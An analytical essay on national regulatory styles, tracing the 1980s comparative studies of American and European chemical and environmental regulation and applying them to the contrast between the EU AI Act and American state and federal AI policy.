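# National regulatory styles and the divergence of American, European and Chinese AI regulation

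## What a regulatory style is: the studies of 1985 and 1986

A regulatory style is a country's habitual way of making and enforcing rules: whom officials consult, how openly they work, what legal form the rules take, and how the parties settle disputes. The idea came from comparative research in the 1970s and 1980s, when political scientists noticed that rich democracies used very different procedures to deal with the same hazards, such as air pollution or chemicals that might cause cancer. Two books gave the idea its usual form. Ronald Brickman, Sheila Jasanoff and Thomas Ilgen published *Controlling Chemicals* in 1985, and David Vogel published *National Styles of Regulation* in 1986. They traced the differences to political institutions and to political culture, meaning the lasting expectations that people in a country share about government, business, experts and law.

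The question has returned with artificial intelligence, which the United States, the European Union and China regulate differently. The older research does not apply neatly to AI, because the books of the 1980s described strict, detailed and bitterly contested rules in America and quiet agreements with industry in Europe, whereas most commentary on AI describes the reverse. The 1980s finding was surprising even at the time, because comparative scholars usually described Americans as attached to the free market and distrustful of large government. Melnick (1986), in *Exceptional Regulation*, noted that several recent studies, including Vogel's, had nevertheless found American regulation more stringent, more adversarial and more ideological than Western Europe's.

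Stringent regulation and adversarial regulation are different things, and conflating them causes much confusion. Looking back on both books in 2000, Jasanoff, in *Technological Risk and Cultures of Rationality*, listed four components of a regulatory style: how the state gathers the views of interested parties, what opportunities the public has to take part, how transparent the process is, and how officials resolve or contain conflict. She distinguished the United States from most other industrial countries on all four. American agencies collect information more formally, admit more participants, keep fuller records and fight more of their disputes in the open. A company or a campaign group can sue an American agency merely because its technical record has a gap. Elsewhere, she wrote, people rarely sued regulators, and then only over a clear violation of a right.

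That list does not include stringency, which is how much a rule demands of those it binds. In *What Makes Uncle Sammy Sue?*, a long review of Vogel's book, the American scholar of law and politics Robert Kagan (1988) gave an example in which style varied while the law stayed the same. An international convention makes the law on damaged cargo virtually the same in the Netherlands and the United States. But a Dutch shipping representative told Kagan that a dispute cost far more in lawyers' bills in New York than in Rotterdam, and that people in New York were more likely to see what they could get away with.

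Regulatory results are also distinct from strictness. Vogel (2003), in *The Politics of Risk Regulation in Europe and the United States*, cited a comparison of sites for liquefied-gas terminals in which California's safety criteria would have ruled out the site that Britain approved in Scotland, while the British criteria would have allowed every candidate site in California. Both governments still eventually approved a terminal.

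### Four countries and the same chemicals

*Controlling Chemicals* compared chemical regulation in the United States, Britain, France and West Germany, paying particular attention to suspected carcinogens. A pesticide is the same molecule in Bonn as in Washington, and regulators in both capitals can read the same toxicology, so if they treat it differently, the science probably doesn't explain why. Jasanoff recounts that national differences persisted, though policy analysts had at first expected the shared science to erode them. European governments gave carcinogens less priority than the Americans did and did not build comparable programmes of testing and risk assessment.

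Yet Brickman, Jasanoff and Ilgen concluded that the four countries had compiled "similar records" in controlling suspected carcinogens. As Vogel points out, they also reported that the United States was more often than not the first to take significant restrictive action, and that British agencies generally wanted more definite evidence before acting. American authorities banned the food colouring Red Dye No. 2, for instance, while European authorities only restricted it. American statutes also went further. The Delaney clauses forbade any food additive that induced cancer in animals that ate it, and no European country had an equivalent. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 covered chemicals already on the market as well as new ones, while the European Community's law of 1979 set up procedures only for new ones.

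These two findings fit together if "record" means the list of substances that a government eventually brought under control. But timing also matters, because a government that acts years earlier spares people years of exposure even if the lists later match. The book therefore supports the claim that the four had roughly similar records in the long run, though America was ahead at many points before then.

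Countries differed more sharply in how officials justified their decisions. Jasanoff writes in *Risk and Regulation* that the book's lesson is that governments deciding on incomplete and contested knowledge use different means of persuasion, and that American regulators used formal models and numbers more than Europeans did. Her companion study of carcinogens, *Risk Management and Political Culture*, also contrasted countries that refer such questions to expert committees without public debate with countries that argue them out in several forums.

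### Brickman's argument about legitimacy

A year before the book, Brickman published *Science and the Politics of Toxic Chemical Regulation*, an article on why American officials needed the numbers more. He started from the American disputes over DDT, saccharin and formaldehyde, in which each side fielded its own experts. Chemical hazards rarely set off such disputes in Europe, although the conditions that many observers thought made them unavoidable were present there too: officials needed scientific advice that scientists could not make definite, values clashed, and powerful groups lined up on opposite sides. Brickman reasoned that the explanation had to be something Europe and America did not share, and he looked for it in their political institutions.

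His argument depends on legitimation, the means by which officials get others to accept a decision as rightful. An official can appeal to science. She can also rely on hierarchy, where people accept the decision because her office entitles her to make it, or on cooptation, where the affected parties take part in the decision and so have a stake in it.

Brickman argued that American government severely restricts both hierarchy and cooptation. Congress writes detailed statutes, amends them often and calls agencies to account. Courts and the White House budget office review the agencies' rules. No single body has enough authority to give a final ruling, and procedures that guard against bias leave little room for a private settlement. An administrator in this position turns to science for the authority her office lacks. This is why American agencies have large research budgets, recruit technical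 specialists and produce thick scientific files to accompany their rules.

The same institutions also give opponents ways to attack a rule. In Brickman's phrase, American institutions "both place science on a pedestal and work to knock it off". A company that dislikes a rule can petition the agency, testify at a hearing, lobby a congressional committee, go to court or brief the press, and in each setting it can present its own case without having to compromise. Because the agency has based its decision on science, the company's best move is to find an unproven assumption or a flaw in the analysis. Environmental groups do the same when they think a rule is too weak.

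European officials did not need scientific authority to defend their decisions, because the public tended to defer to the administration and a cabinet with a parliamentary majority shielded it. Much of the bargaining took place in standing advisory committees, such as the French Higher Council on Public Hygiene or the German committee on hazardous substances at work, where scientists and civil servants sat with representatives of the affected interests. Members who hoped to keep their influence had reason to keep the committee working, so they compromised, and their compromises could hide scientific uncertainty. In a typical licensing procedure, the manufacturer supplied test data under standard protocols, officials checked them, a rapporteur reported to the committee, and the committee made a recommendation. This took a few months, compared with years in the United States.

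Brickman did not think the European approach was simply better, because American procedure generated more information and made it harder for anyone to monopolise the relevant knowledge. European procedure limited conflict but left the public unable to tell how far a decision rested on evidence and how far on a bargain. His account of the mechanism is persuasive and testable. If it is right, an American agency with secure authority should rely less on science, and a European agency facing constant litigation should rely on it more. Brickman tested neither prediction in the article, which relies on examples and treats several different European states as one type.

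### Britain and America in Vogel's study

Vogel narrowed the comparison to the United States and Britain and concentrated on environmental policy, where he could draw on many case studies. As Kagan reports from the book, Congress and the federal agencies wrote detailed rules for the whole country, even though the United States is far larger and more varied than Britain and might be expected to leave more to local judgment. These rules ran to scores of pages in the Clean Air Act amendments and hundreds in the official register of regulations. Parliament passed short, broadly worded statutes. British regulators issued few formal rules, many of them only "presumptive limits", and left regional and local officials to work out controls for each source of pollution.

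American and British rule-making differed just as much. An American agency had to publish its draft rule, often had to hold public hearings, and had to set out the scientific, technical and economic evidence for the standard it chose, all of which a court might review. Britain's chief air pollution agency, the Alkali Inspectorate, typically set its limits after private talks with technical staff from the companies or their trade associations. Environmental groups often took no part, and judges seldom intervened.

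Kagan retells an episode that shows how far American and British expectations of regulators diverged. In 1983 Ann Gorsuch lost her post as head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), the federal pollution regulator, after a congressional investigation revealed that her officials had let Dow Chemical suggest changes to a draft report on dioxin near one of its plants. Vogel remarked that a British official would have faced criticism in Parliament for issuing such a report without consulting the industry.

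The American clean air and water acts fixed deadlines for compliance and set penalties of up to $25,000 for each day of excessive emissions. American officials did not prosecute automatically, but they often threatened to and, by Vogel's account, did so far more often than officials in any other industrial democracy. British inspectors relied on persuasion and technical advice and almost never prosecuted. They saw a prosecution as a sign that they had failed, while Americans saw it as evidence that the regulator was honest.

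Strict American rules achieved less than the statutes required. Firms fought rules they found unreasonable, agencies granted extensions and exemptions, and Congress gave special relief to struggling industries such as steel and copper smelting. Vogel called the difference between law and practice an "enforcement gap". He also argued that strict rules could reduce the total amount of regulation, because an agency busy with litigation over one substance had no time for the next.

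British companies had much less to complain about. Vogel interviewed scores of executives in Britain, including some at subsidiaries of American multinationals, and none could name a time when regulators had required something the firm thought unreasonable. Kagan observes that American readers will probably conclude that British regulators had asked too little. The interviews cannot rule this out, because firms would be content under either sensible or weak regulation. Vogel answered by comparing environmental results in the two countries. Fish had returned to both the Thames and Lake Erie, and levels of particulates and sulphur dioxide in the air had fallen sharply in both countries. He found no clear evidence that either nation's policies had been significantly more effective.

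That is a weaker claim than saying the two were equally effective. The Americans concentrated on car exhaust and the British on preserving green belts, so no single scale measures both. Still, if fines of $25,000 a day had cleaned the air much more than talks with an inspector, the difference should have been easier to find. Kagan draws a parallel with coal mining, where American inspectors imposed 140,000 fines in 1980. The criminologist John Braithwaite found that this approach had improved safety, but not noticeably more than persuasion had in Britain and France.

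A comparison of two or four countries can refute a claim that something is universal. Brickman's European cases, for example, show that technical regulation does not have to end in a war of experts. But so few countries cannot isolate a cause. America differs from Britain in its courts, its legislature, its trade associations and the outlook of its business class (Vogel's favoured explanation), and the sample contains no country that differs in just one of these. Case studies are good for following a single decision from beginning to end, but they cannot show how common a pattern is, particularly when researchers choose chemicals and pollution, where the costs are high and quarrels likely. Vogel partly addressed this problem by reviewing other people's studies of drug testing, workplace safety, securities and banking, and found the same contrast there. Kagan, however, saw enough variety within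 the United States to doubt that one style covers the whole country.

### Aldrin and dieldrin

Aldrin and dieldrin were insecticides that American farmers used mainly against soil pests in corn. Aldrin breaks down quickly into dieldrin, which persists in the soil for years and accumulates in animal and human fat. In *Carcinogenic Risk Assessment in the United States and Great Britain*, Gillespie, Eva and Johnston (1979) asked why American authorities judged the two chemicals carcinogenic and British authorities did not, when both had the same evidence.

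In December 1970 the Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group, petitioned the EPA to act. The agency could cancel a pesticide's registration after a hearing that might last for years, or suspend it in the meantime if it found an "imminent hazard". In March 1971 it began cancellation but declined to suspend. The group went to court, which sent the decision back to the agency. In December 1972 the EPA declined again, finding the evidence of cancer too tentative. The cancellation hearing opened in August 1973. A year into it the agency reversed its position, and on 1 October 1974 it suspended most uses. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld nearly all of that order in *Environmental Defense Fund, Inc. v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1975).

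The EPA relied on tumours in five strains of mice and on what it called a strong probability of cancer in rats. Some of its evidence came from pathologists who had re-examined slides from government experiments of the early 1960s. Shell, the only American manufacturer, replied that mouse livers are unusually prone to cancer and that nobody could safely draw conclusions about people from mice. The D.C. Circuit answered that the statute required the manufacturer to prove safety, and that respectable scientific authority on the agency's side was enough for a suspension, even if other respectable scientists disagreed. By then Shell had called 125 witnesses in the cancellation hearing and the EPA 66, and the judge in the suspension hearing had admitted nearly 11,000 pages of transcript from the cancellation hearing.

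Brickman's mechanism is visible in a prediction by EPA lawyers that another year and a half of dieldrin use would cause cancer in as many as 230,000 Americans. The Environmental Law Reporter's *EPA Delays Ban on Cancer-Producing Pesticide Dieldrin* (1974), which openly favours a ban, explains the calculation. The lawyers took a maximum risk of one in a thousand from the animal data and applied it to the whole population, assuming that everyone consumed the same amount, was equally susceptible and would respond as the animals had. Adrian Gross, the government scientist whose data they used, would neither endorse nor dispute the estimate so long as people understood the assumptions.

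Shell's lawyer compared the figure with the 545,000 non-skin cancers Americans developed each year from all causes, as though the EPA's figure were also annual. He also wrote to a government lawyer in Gross's parent department about the testimony. The hearing judge then ordered that such approaches go first through the lawyers for the side calling the witness. Meanwhile, the congressman whose subcommittee reviewed the EPA's budget let the agency know he was concerned about a ban. In the appeals court, the Secretary of Agriculture, with his own lawyers, challenged an order that the Justice Department was defending.

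British officials had by then been restricting the same chemicals for more than a decade. Hansard (1961), the official record of Parliament, contains a reply to a question about harm to wildlife, which reports an agreement with manufacturers to stop using them as dressings on spring-sown grain from January 1962. In Hansard (1964) the agriculture minister told the Commons that his advisory committee rejected the charge that these pesticides were a cancer hazard to man. The committee wanted to curb their build-up in the environment, however, so aldrin fertilisers, garden products and sheep dips were to be withdrawn. The manufacturers disagreed strongly with the science but promised to co-operate. The minister had received the committee's report about a month earlier and had since consulted the interested organisations. He published the report on the day he announced his decision.

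A junior minister confirmed in Hansard (1965) that these restrictions were all voluntary and that the government had no power to impose a prohibition. British experts, too, disagreed about the cancer risk. Hansard (1967) records a question citing a food committee's advice to keep human intake as low as possible until more was known about "possible carcinogenic properties". The government thought it premature to legislate. In Hansard (1969), another minister reported that the pesticides committee had found no evidence of harm to people, and announced further withdrawals with the industry's co-operation. Members complained that they could not get the report until he had spoken. In Hansard (1985) the government still listed dieldrin products under what it called a formally negotiated agreement with industry. In Hansard (1989) a minister finally stated that nobody could legally supply or use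 either chemical.

Vogel was therefore mistaken when he wrote in 2003 that Britain "imposed no restrictions". British officials made no finding of cancer risk and for many years had no legal ban, but they ended some uses long before the EPA did. Britain was stricter in 1965, judging by these agreements, and America was stricter after October 1974, but the contrast in their regulatory styles held throughout.

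Regulatory style explains how the two countries reached opposite verdicts on cancer better than it explains the verdicts themselves. Gillespie and colleagues pointed to several causes: uncertain evidence, different standards for calling something a carcinogen, the way each country regulated pesticides, cultural and economic considerations, and the choice of agency in charge. In Britain that was the agriculture ministry, whose minister, one member said in Hansard, had been "judge and jury and accused in the same case". The EPA had twice declined to suspend the chemicals under the same American institutions before it reversed itself, partly because of re-read slides that the British committees of 1964 and 1969 could not have considered. The petition, the court's remand and the long hearing kept the question open in Washington until that evidence arrived. In London an advisory committee had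 already decided the question, and outsiders had few ways to make it reconsider.

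## What produces a style, and whether it lasts

Using the studies of the 1980s as a guide to later technologies requires a causal argument that countries have distinct political cultures or institutions, that these shape regulation across many issues and change slowly, and that officials will therefore treat a new hazard much as they treated the old ones. If any of these premises fails, knowing how Britain and America dealt with dieldrin is little help in predicting how they will deal with anything else.

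Cary Coglianese, an American scholar of regulation, warned in The Regulatory Review's *Robert A. Kagan* that it is circular to explain people's actions by a style that researchers inferred from those same actions. For example, if the evidence for an adversarial American style is that Americans sue their agencies, the style cannot also be the reason they sue. The cause has to be something researchers can observe separately, such as the outlook of business executives or the powers of the courts.

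Impressions of a style can also be badly wrong. Scholars used to repeat that interest groups challenged 80 per cent of the EPA's regulations. Coglianese checked the court records and found that closer to 80 per cent were never challenged in court. American agencies may still face more lawsuits than European ones, but far fewer than the old figure implied.

### Business culture or political structure

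Vogel traced the contrast between Britain and America mainly to business. As Kagan summarises the argument, British industrialists had absorbed the Victorian reaction against the ugliness and injustice of industrial life. They wanted the standing of gentlemen, and accepting reasonable limits on profit was a way to show they had earned it. They deferred to civil servants from Oxford and Cambridge, and the public did not particularly mistrust large companies. In America, making money remained the chief interest of the upper class, and executives looked down on civil servants. The public did not trust companies to behave well or officials to resist them. When pollution became a political issue in the 1960s, American reformers blamed corporate greed and agencies captured by industry, so they insisted on coercive laws.

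Vogel wrote in a single paragraph that each country's businesses got the regulation they deserved and that each country's officials got the response they deserved. The first claim implies that business resistance produces harsh rules, and the second that harsh rules produce resistance. Kagan thought both could happen, since strict enforcement is appropriate for firms that would resist anyway but antagonises firms that would have co-operated. But if regulation helps to shape business attitudes, those attitudes are not an independent cause of regulation.

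Kagan also found the explanation too narrow, because Americans litigate just as hard over matters that have little to do with big business. Most democracies leave the rules on police questioning to ministries or senior officers, while American courts write them when deciding disputes between prosecutors and defence lawyers. State and federal appeal courts issued more than a thousand opinions a year about schools. A law meant to stop schools from segregating disabled children in separate classrooms produced as much litigation as the laws against dumping factory waste.

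He also found it too broad, because styles vary inside America. Inspectors from one federal agency enforced the same law on restoring strip mines in Appalachia and on the Western plains. The Appalachian inspectors applied the rules strictly, while the Western ones issued far fewer citations and stop-work orders. Shover and colleagues attributed the difference to the mining companies. In the West, a few large corporations employed their own environmental specialists and saw the inspectors regularly. Appalachia had many small firms, often barely profitable, for which compliance cost more per ton. Grabosky and Braithwaite similarly found that, among 91 Australian agencies, those that dealt with many kinds of small companies and rarely met them were the most likely to prosecute.

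Variation within a country does not rule out a difference between countries, and Kagan accepted that American law was on the whole unusually adversarial. He called this adversarial legalism, meaning a reliance on detailed rules, litigation, heavy penalties and judicial review. He objected to a cultural explanation mainly because this way of regulating was only about twenty years old in 1988. For some eighty years before that, state and local officials had regulated health, land use and pollution co-operatively, even though Americans may well have distrusted big business throughout.

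Kagan's explanation, like Brickman's, starts from how American institutions divide power. No disciplined party controls both the executive and the legislature, so sponsors must assemble a new coalition for each bill. Coalition members don't trust one another or the officials who will apply the law, so they write their bargain down in detail. The losers can continue the fight in court, which gives the winners a reason to make the text even more specific. Congress also depends on state officials to carry out many federal laws, and when it doubts their commitment, it lets citizens sue them.

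The separation of powers is also much older than the 1960s, so structure alone explains the timing no better than culture does. Kagan argued that new environmental and consumer groups, and politicians who built careers on their causes, learned to use openings that the constitution had long provided. He cited Scholz and Feng's study of workplace safety enforcement in the fifty states. Serious citations and fines fell when Reagan succeeded Carter and where Republicans held state office. They rose most strongly with the rate of safety complaints, which Scholz and Feng took as a sign of organised labour's strength. But complaints also lead inspectors to real violations, so that result does not measure political pressure alone.

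*Regulatory Encounters*, a later volume that Kagan co-edited and Coglianese describes, provides better evidence against the business-culture thesis. It follows multinational corporations as they dealt with regulators in different countries. Managers of the American operations generally reported longer forms, more detailed permits, more authorities to satisfy and longer delays. Since the same corporation operated in each country, its corporate culture is unlikely to explain the difference, although local managers may still have differed.

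### What a public accepts as proof

Jasanoff pointed out that analysts who explain each case by its own circumstances will not notice when a country keeps responding in the same way. Analysts have plausibly attributed the muted French protests against nuclear power to France's dependence on it, for example, and German hostility to biotechnology to memories of the Nazi era. Economic interest, the most obvious general explanation, cannot account for cases in which governments choose rules that burden their own industries, as European governments often have.

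Jasanoff called the recurring pattern political culture, but conceded that many scholars found the concept unhelpful because it was simply "the residue that remains" when other explanations had failed. A concept defined that way cannot be used to make predictions. She was equally critical of purely structural accounts, because they take institutions as given and so cannot explain why institutions change, or why similar countries define the same problem differently.

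Her later concept of civic epistemology, developed in *Designs on Nature* (2005), is more specific. It refers to how a country's public expects officials to demonstrate and test the knowledge behind their decisions. Her essay of 2000 had already contrasted American reliance on numbers with British trust in public servants of proven judgment and German trust in broadly representative committees. *Regulatory diversity*, Erik Millstone's review of the book in Issues in Science and Technology, reports a similar contrast in biotechnology, where American officials justified their decisions by science, British officials by expertise and German officials by the rationality of institutions.

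Biotechnology was a new hazard, so it tests whether old regulatory habits carry over, and by Jasanoff's account they did. American regulators decided that genetic engineering posed no special danger as a process and looked only at its products. The British continued to treat the process itself as novel and poorly understood. Germans saw genetic engineering as a threat to human identity and a possible extension of state power, and wanted a law devoted to the whole field.

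Public attitudes are harder to fit into this account. Polls in the late 1990s found Europeans alarmed by genetically modified (GM) crops and fairly relaxed about medical biotechnology, while Americans showed the opposite pattern. A difference in general tolerance for risk cannot explain this. American food policy did not simply follow public opinion either. Millstone cites an unpublished government survey in which about 74 per cent of Americans wanted labels on food with GM ingredients, but the administration did not support labelling. Europe began to require labels in 1997. Shoppers then said they would refuse the labelled products, retailers stopped stocking them, and manufacturers changed their ingredients. Some of the apparent cultural difference between consumers therefore resulted from the regulation.

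Coglianese's warning about circularity also applies to civic epistemology. A researcher who infers a country's civic epistemology from its debates on biotechnology needs other evidence of it, perhaps from earlier disputes over chemicals, before using it to explain those debates.

### The transatlantic reversal

By 2003 Vogel had concluded that American regulation was no longer stricter than Europe's overall. In the 1970s the EPA had moved to ban chlorofluorocarbons, the gases that damage the ozone layer, from most aerosol cans. Norway and Sweden did the same, but the European Community agreed only to a 30 per cent cut by 1981. From the mid-1980s Europe began to overtake America, restricting hormones in beef, growth hormone for dairy cows, GM crops and heavy metals in electronic goods, which America regulated more loosely or not at all. America stayed stricter on some matters, including car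 exhaust and cheese made from raw milk.

Vogel attributed Europe's change to public scandals, greener politics and the growing powers of the EU. British ministers had insisted for years that beef from herds with mad cow disease was safe, until in 1996 they announced that people had probably caught a fatal illness from it. In France more than a thousand haemophiliacs died after treatment with HIV-contaminated blood. Green parties entered several governments, and successive treaties strengthened the European Parliament, where environmental and consumer groups had allies. American politicians, meanwhile, were learning from cases of excessive caution. School districts had spent billions removing asbestos with little or no benefit to health, and slow approvals had kept useful drugs from patients.

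These causes are mostly events, elections and treaties, which can change a country's policy within a few years. They also altered the attitudes on which Vogel's earlier explanation relied. In 1986 he contrasted British trust in officials with American suspicion. In 2003 he cited figures according to which 90 per cent of Americans believed what their agriculture department told them about biotechnology, while 12 per cent of Europeans trusted their national regulators. The two questions differed, but a gap of that size is hard to reconcile with lasting national attitudes to authority.

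However, Vogel chose his examples himself, and other examples might have produced a different history. Hammitt, Wiener and colleagues (2005) instead selected cases at random for *Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States*. They gathered 11,992 descriptions of risks from 403 published lists. They removed risks from other regions and those no government could regulate, such as a friend not appreciating a gift, then merged duplicates, which left 2,878 distinct risks. From these they drew a sample of 100.

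Two of the researchers compared the European and American rules on each risk for every year from 1970 to 2004. They scored each year +1 if the European rules were stricter, −1 if the American rules were, and 0 if the rules were equally strict or they could not tell. Whichever side acted first therefore counted as stricter until the other caught up. The researchers also rated their confidence in each judgment from 0 to 3 and weighted the scores by these ratings.

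Over the whole period the average score was −0.02 without the weights and +0.04 with them, and neither figure differed significantly from zero. Europe did become relatively stricter after about 1990, but only slightly. The unweighted shift across the whole period can be worked out from the changes in individual risks:

| Change in the stricter side | Risks | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Equal to Europe | 9 | +9 |
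| America to equal | 7 | +7 |
| America to Europe | 5 | +10 |
| Equal to America | 11 | −11 |
| Europe to equal | 2 | −2 |
| Europe to America | 1 | −2 |

The net movement is 11 points across 100 risks, or 0.11 on a scale from −1 to +1. Of the other 65 risks, 33 were tied throughout, 20 had the same leader throughout and 12 followed a more complicated path. For 12 of the 33 ties, the researchers found no information about regulation on either side and recorded a tie by default.

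Hammitt and colleagues compared the timing and stringency of rules on paper, but not enforcement, consultation, openness or lawsuits. Their study is good evidence against a fixed national attitude to risk, but they did not test whether Americans and Europeans make their rules in characteristically different ways. Their conclusion that there were "no simple or categorical national styles of regulation" is therefore broader than their scores support.

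Vogel restated his case in *The Politics of Precaution* (2012). Wiener, Swedlow and colleagues (2013) replied in *Better Ways to Study Regulatory Elephants* that only five per cent of the sampled risks had shifted from stricter regulation in America to stricter regulation in Europe. Vogel said he was concerned with important risks caused by business. When his critics narrowed the sample to the roughly 80 health and safety risks caused by business, the share rose only to six per cent. That figure leaves out the 16 risks that moved part of the way towards Europe. It also weights every risk equally, but Wiener and colleagues answered that America had been stricter since 1990 on tobacco and fine-particle air pollution, which do enormous harm to health. Both sides agreed that fixed cultures of risk could not explain the record.

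A reversal in whether America or Europe has the stricter rules refutes the idea that Americans are by temperament more or less cautious than Europeans, but it is much weaker evidence against a theory about procedure. In the 1970s, American judges upheld strict rules based on suggestive evidence. After a 1980 Supreme Court decision, agencies in effect had to quantify the risks they regulated, and a more conservative judiciary began to question rules as too protective or too costly. Judicial review remained central, but it went from supporting strict rules to discouraging them. Likewise, looser American rules on AI would not by themselves show that the American style had disappeared.

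GM food is a more serious problem for the theory, because American and European procedures also seemed to be reversed. Vogel observed that American officials worked closely with the industry and with little public involvement, while Europeans fought over the issue publicly. Campaigners challenged the French government's approval of a GM maize in the country's highest administrative court, which found that the government had not properly applied the precautionary principle. One such case may be an exception, but if the theory's defenders treat every contrary case as an exception, nothing can show the theory to be wrong. They should therefore say in advance what would count against it, such as a lasting growth of American-style litigation in Europe.

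### Whether Europe has become litigious

The political scientist R. Daniel Kelemen argued that such litigation was growing in the EU. The EU is a useful test because it is not a nation and did not inherit a single business class or civil service. If political structure produces a regulatory style, the EU should acquire one that suits its own institutions, regardless of its member states' habits.

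*The Rise of Eurolegalism* (Kelemen, The Regulatory Review, 2011) traces the EU's regulatory style to the single market and the EU's own structure. National ministries had been able to settle matters informally with a few domestic companies they had known for years. Once foreign competitors arrived, those understandings no longer worked, and governments turned to formal, public rules made at EU level. The EU divides power among the Commission, the Council and the Parliament, and between itself and its member states. It also had only about 25,000 staff, too few to enforce its laws across a continent. Its lawmakers therefore wrote detailed rights into legislation and invited companies and individuals to enforce them in national courts. Kelemen called the result Eurolegalism and expected it to remain milder than the American version because national legal institutions would restrain it.

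This is close to Kagan's explanation of America, but Kagan did not accept that it applied to Europe. According to Kelemen's *Kagan the Comparativist* (The Regulatory Review, 2013), Kagan thought entrenched national legal cultures and institutions would keep adversarial legalism out of Europe. He had explained the American style chiefly by political structure, but relied heavily on legal tradition to explain why Europe would not copy it.

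The law scholar Francesca Bignami studied the regulation of personal data and reached a different conclusion in *Cooperative Legalism and the Non-Americanization of European Regulatory Styles* (2011). She agreed that market liberalisation and the EU were making European countries more alike, but found them converging on what she called cooperative legalism, which combines agencies that punish in order to deter with self-regulation by industry. Bignami and Kelemen later reviewed the debate together in *Kagan's Atlantic Crossing* (2017). Their remaining disagreement was largely about whether private litigants or agencies working with industry enforce the rules.

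*Legalism without adversarialism?* (Foster, 2024) examines competition and securities law, the fields where scholars most expected Eurolegalism to take hold. The Commission had repeatedly proposed a larger independent role for private lawsuits. Member states, which can amend or veto most EU legislation through the Council, wanted to keep control of enforcement and of their own court procedures. Business groups feared the cost, and opponents cited American litigation as a warning. The EU either rejected the proposals or adopted much narrower ones. Ordinary court rules also discourage private suits. In nearly all European countries the loser pays the winner's costs, and lawyers may not work for a share of the damages. Private competition claims have increased, but most come after a public agency has established a breach.

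Foster calls this arrangement bureaucratic legalism, meaning formal rules that officials enforce through a hierarchy. Two fields cannot settle the matter for all EU law, but the prediction failed where it should have been easiest to confirm, which casts doubt on it. His evidence also fills a gap in the structural argument. A divided government gives some lawmakers a reason to encourage lawsuits but gives others the power to block them.

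None of these scholars thinks that Europe still regulates as Brickman and Vogel described. Within about a generation, European rules became far more formal and open, and in many fields published rules that courts can enforce replaced quiet bargains between officials and familiar companies. Europe still relies mainly on public officials to enforce its rules, however, and private litigation remains secondary. The premise that styles change slowly therefore holds for only some parts of a style.

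## American and European AI regulation compared by style

In *A question of style?*, Harcourt, Radaelli and Trein (2026) applied the older research to AI. They combined the concept of regulatory style with the broader one of policy style, which describes whether a government making any kind of policy tends to anticipate problems or react to them, and to impose decisions or seek consensus. By their account, the EU anticipates problems and imposes decisions. Its AI Act of 2024, a general law that sets duties according to risk, tries to cover hazards before they appear. American federal policy is piecemeal and mostly voluntary, but the states pass many binding laws, usually for one sector or in response to a risk that is already clear.

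Harcourt and colleagues also argued that the European rules are hard to adapt and enforce, and that the American approach is "more stringent in practice" because officials and courts can enforce it more easily. The second claim conflicts with the popular story that Europe regulates while America innovates. Gundani-Charumbira (2026) reports in *How Wide is the Atlantic?* that this story was the subject of a recent transatlantic conference.

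*EU's AI "guardrails" cannot absorb rapid changes in technology, study warns*, the University of Exeter's summary of the study, reports that the three scholars contrast European guardrails with American leashes, which a regulator can pull when needed. *Leashes, not guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) uses the leash image more narrowly, to mean management-based regulation, under which a firm must set up its own system for finding and controlling risks. The AI Act contains a good deal of this, since it requires developers of high-risk systems to run a risk-management process for as long as the system is in use. The metaphor therefore separates American and European regulation less clearly than the summary suggests.

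### A long statute and its standards committees

The AI Act follows the pattern of EU product-safety law. If a system has a use on the Act's high-risk list, such as screening job applicants, the developer must manage its risks, document how it works and check it against the Act's requirements before selling it. This is called ex ante control. In most cases the developer does the check itself and then signs a declaration that the system conforms.

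The requirements are general. For example, a developer must achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, but the statute does not give a number. European standards bodies are writing the details in technical committees, where company engineers do much of the work, and a firm that follows the published standard is presumed to comply with the law. Experts and affected parties bargain in these committees out of public view, much as they did in the advisory bodies that Brickman described in the 1980s.

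European product-safety law suits AI less well than it suits lifts or toys. According to *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025), the Act is new in two ways. It extends product-safety law from health and safety to fundamental rights, and it regulates a technology with uses everywhere through procedures designed for particular classes of product. Engineers can agree on how hot a battery may get, but they don't have the same authority to decide how much unequal treatment by a hiring program is acceptable. *The European Union's AI Act*, a chapter from Cambridge University Press, argues that the law leaves such tasks largely to AI providers, without adequate oversight.

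The EU used a code of practice for general-purpose models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT. Independent experts drafted it in 2024 and 2025 after consulting nearly a thousand companies, academics and campaign groups. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused. But the code is based on duties in the Act, so a company that doesn't sign must show the Commission that it meets them another way.

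The text of the Act is much less like European regulation of the 1980s. It has 113 articles, fixed deadlines and fines of up to seven per cent of a company's worldwide turnover. In this it resembles the American clean air law of the 1970s that Vogel described. When that law's deadlines arrived, Congress and the EPA gave industry extensions. The EU has now done the same through the "digital omnibus", an amending law that the Commission proposed in November 2025. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, it took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk duties were due to begin. The amended timetable is as follows.

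| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | First bans on particular practices |
| August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models |
| August 2026 | Duties to disclose AI, including chatbots |
| December 2026 | Two further bans |
| December 2027 | Duties for listed high-risk uses (originally August 2026) |
| August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in products already under EU safety law (originally August 2027) |

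Besides introducing delays, the omnibus gave the AI Office, the Commission's specialist unit, a larger role in enforcement (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). National authorities still handle the rest of enforcement, a division that *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) treats as a basic feature of the European system.

### State laws and an agreement at the White House

Congress has passed no general AI law. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) reports that the states introduced about 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150. Three of the most ambitious state laws complement one another. California requires developers of the most capable models to disclose how they handle risk, New York adds incident reporting and an oversight office, and Illinois, under a law enacted in July 2026, requires an independent audit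 of developers' safety practices.

The federal government has spent the past year trying to override state AI laws without a statute, mainly through an executive order, a framework for legislation and a proposed agency statement. In July 2025 the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to drop a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. The order President Trump signed that December overturned no state law by itself, as Taft's *Executive Order 14365* points out, but it told agencies to challenge state laws and attach conditions to federal money. A litigation task force created under the order has the "sole responsibility" of contesting state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). The Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI sued over Colorado's AI Act, the state law closest to the European one. In May 2026, before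 any court had ruled, Colorado replaced the act with a weaker law based on giving people notice.

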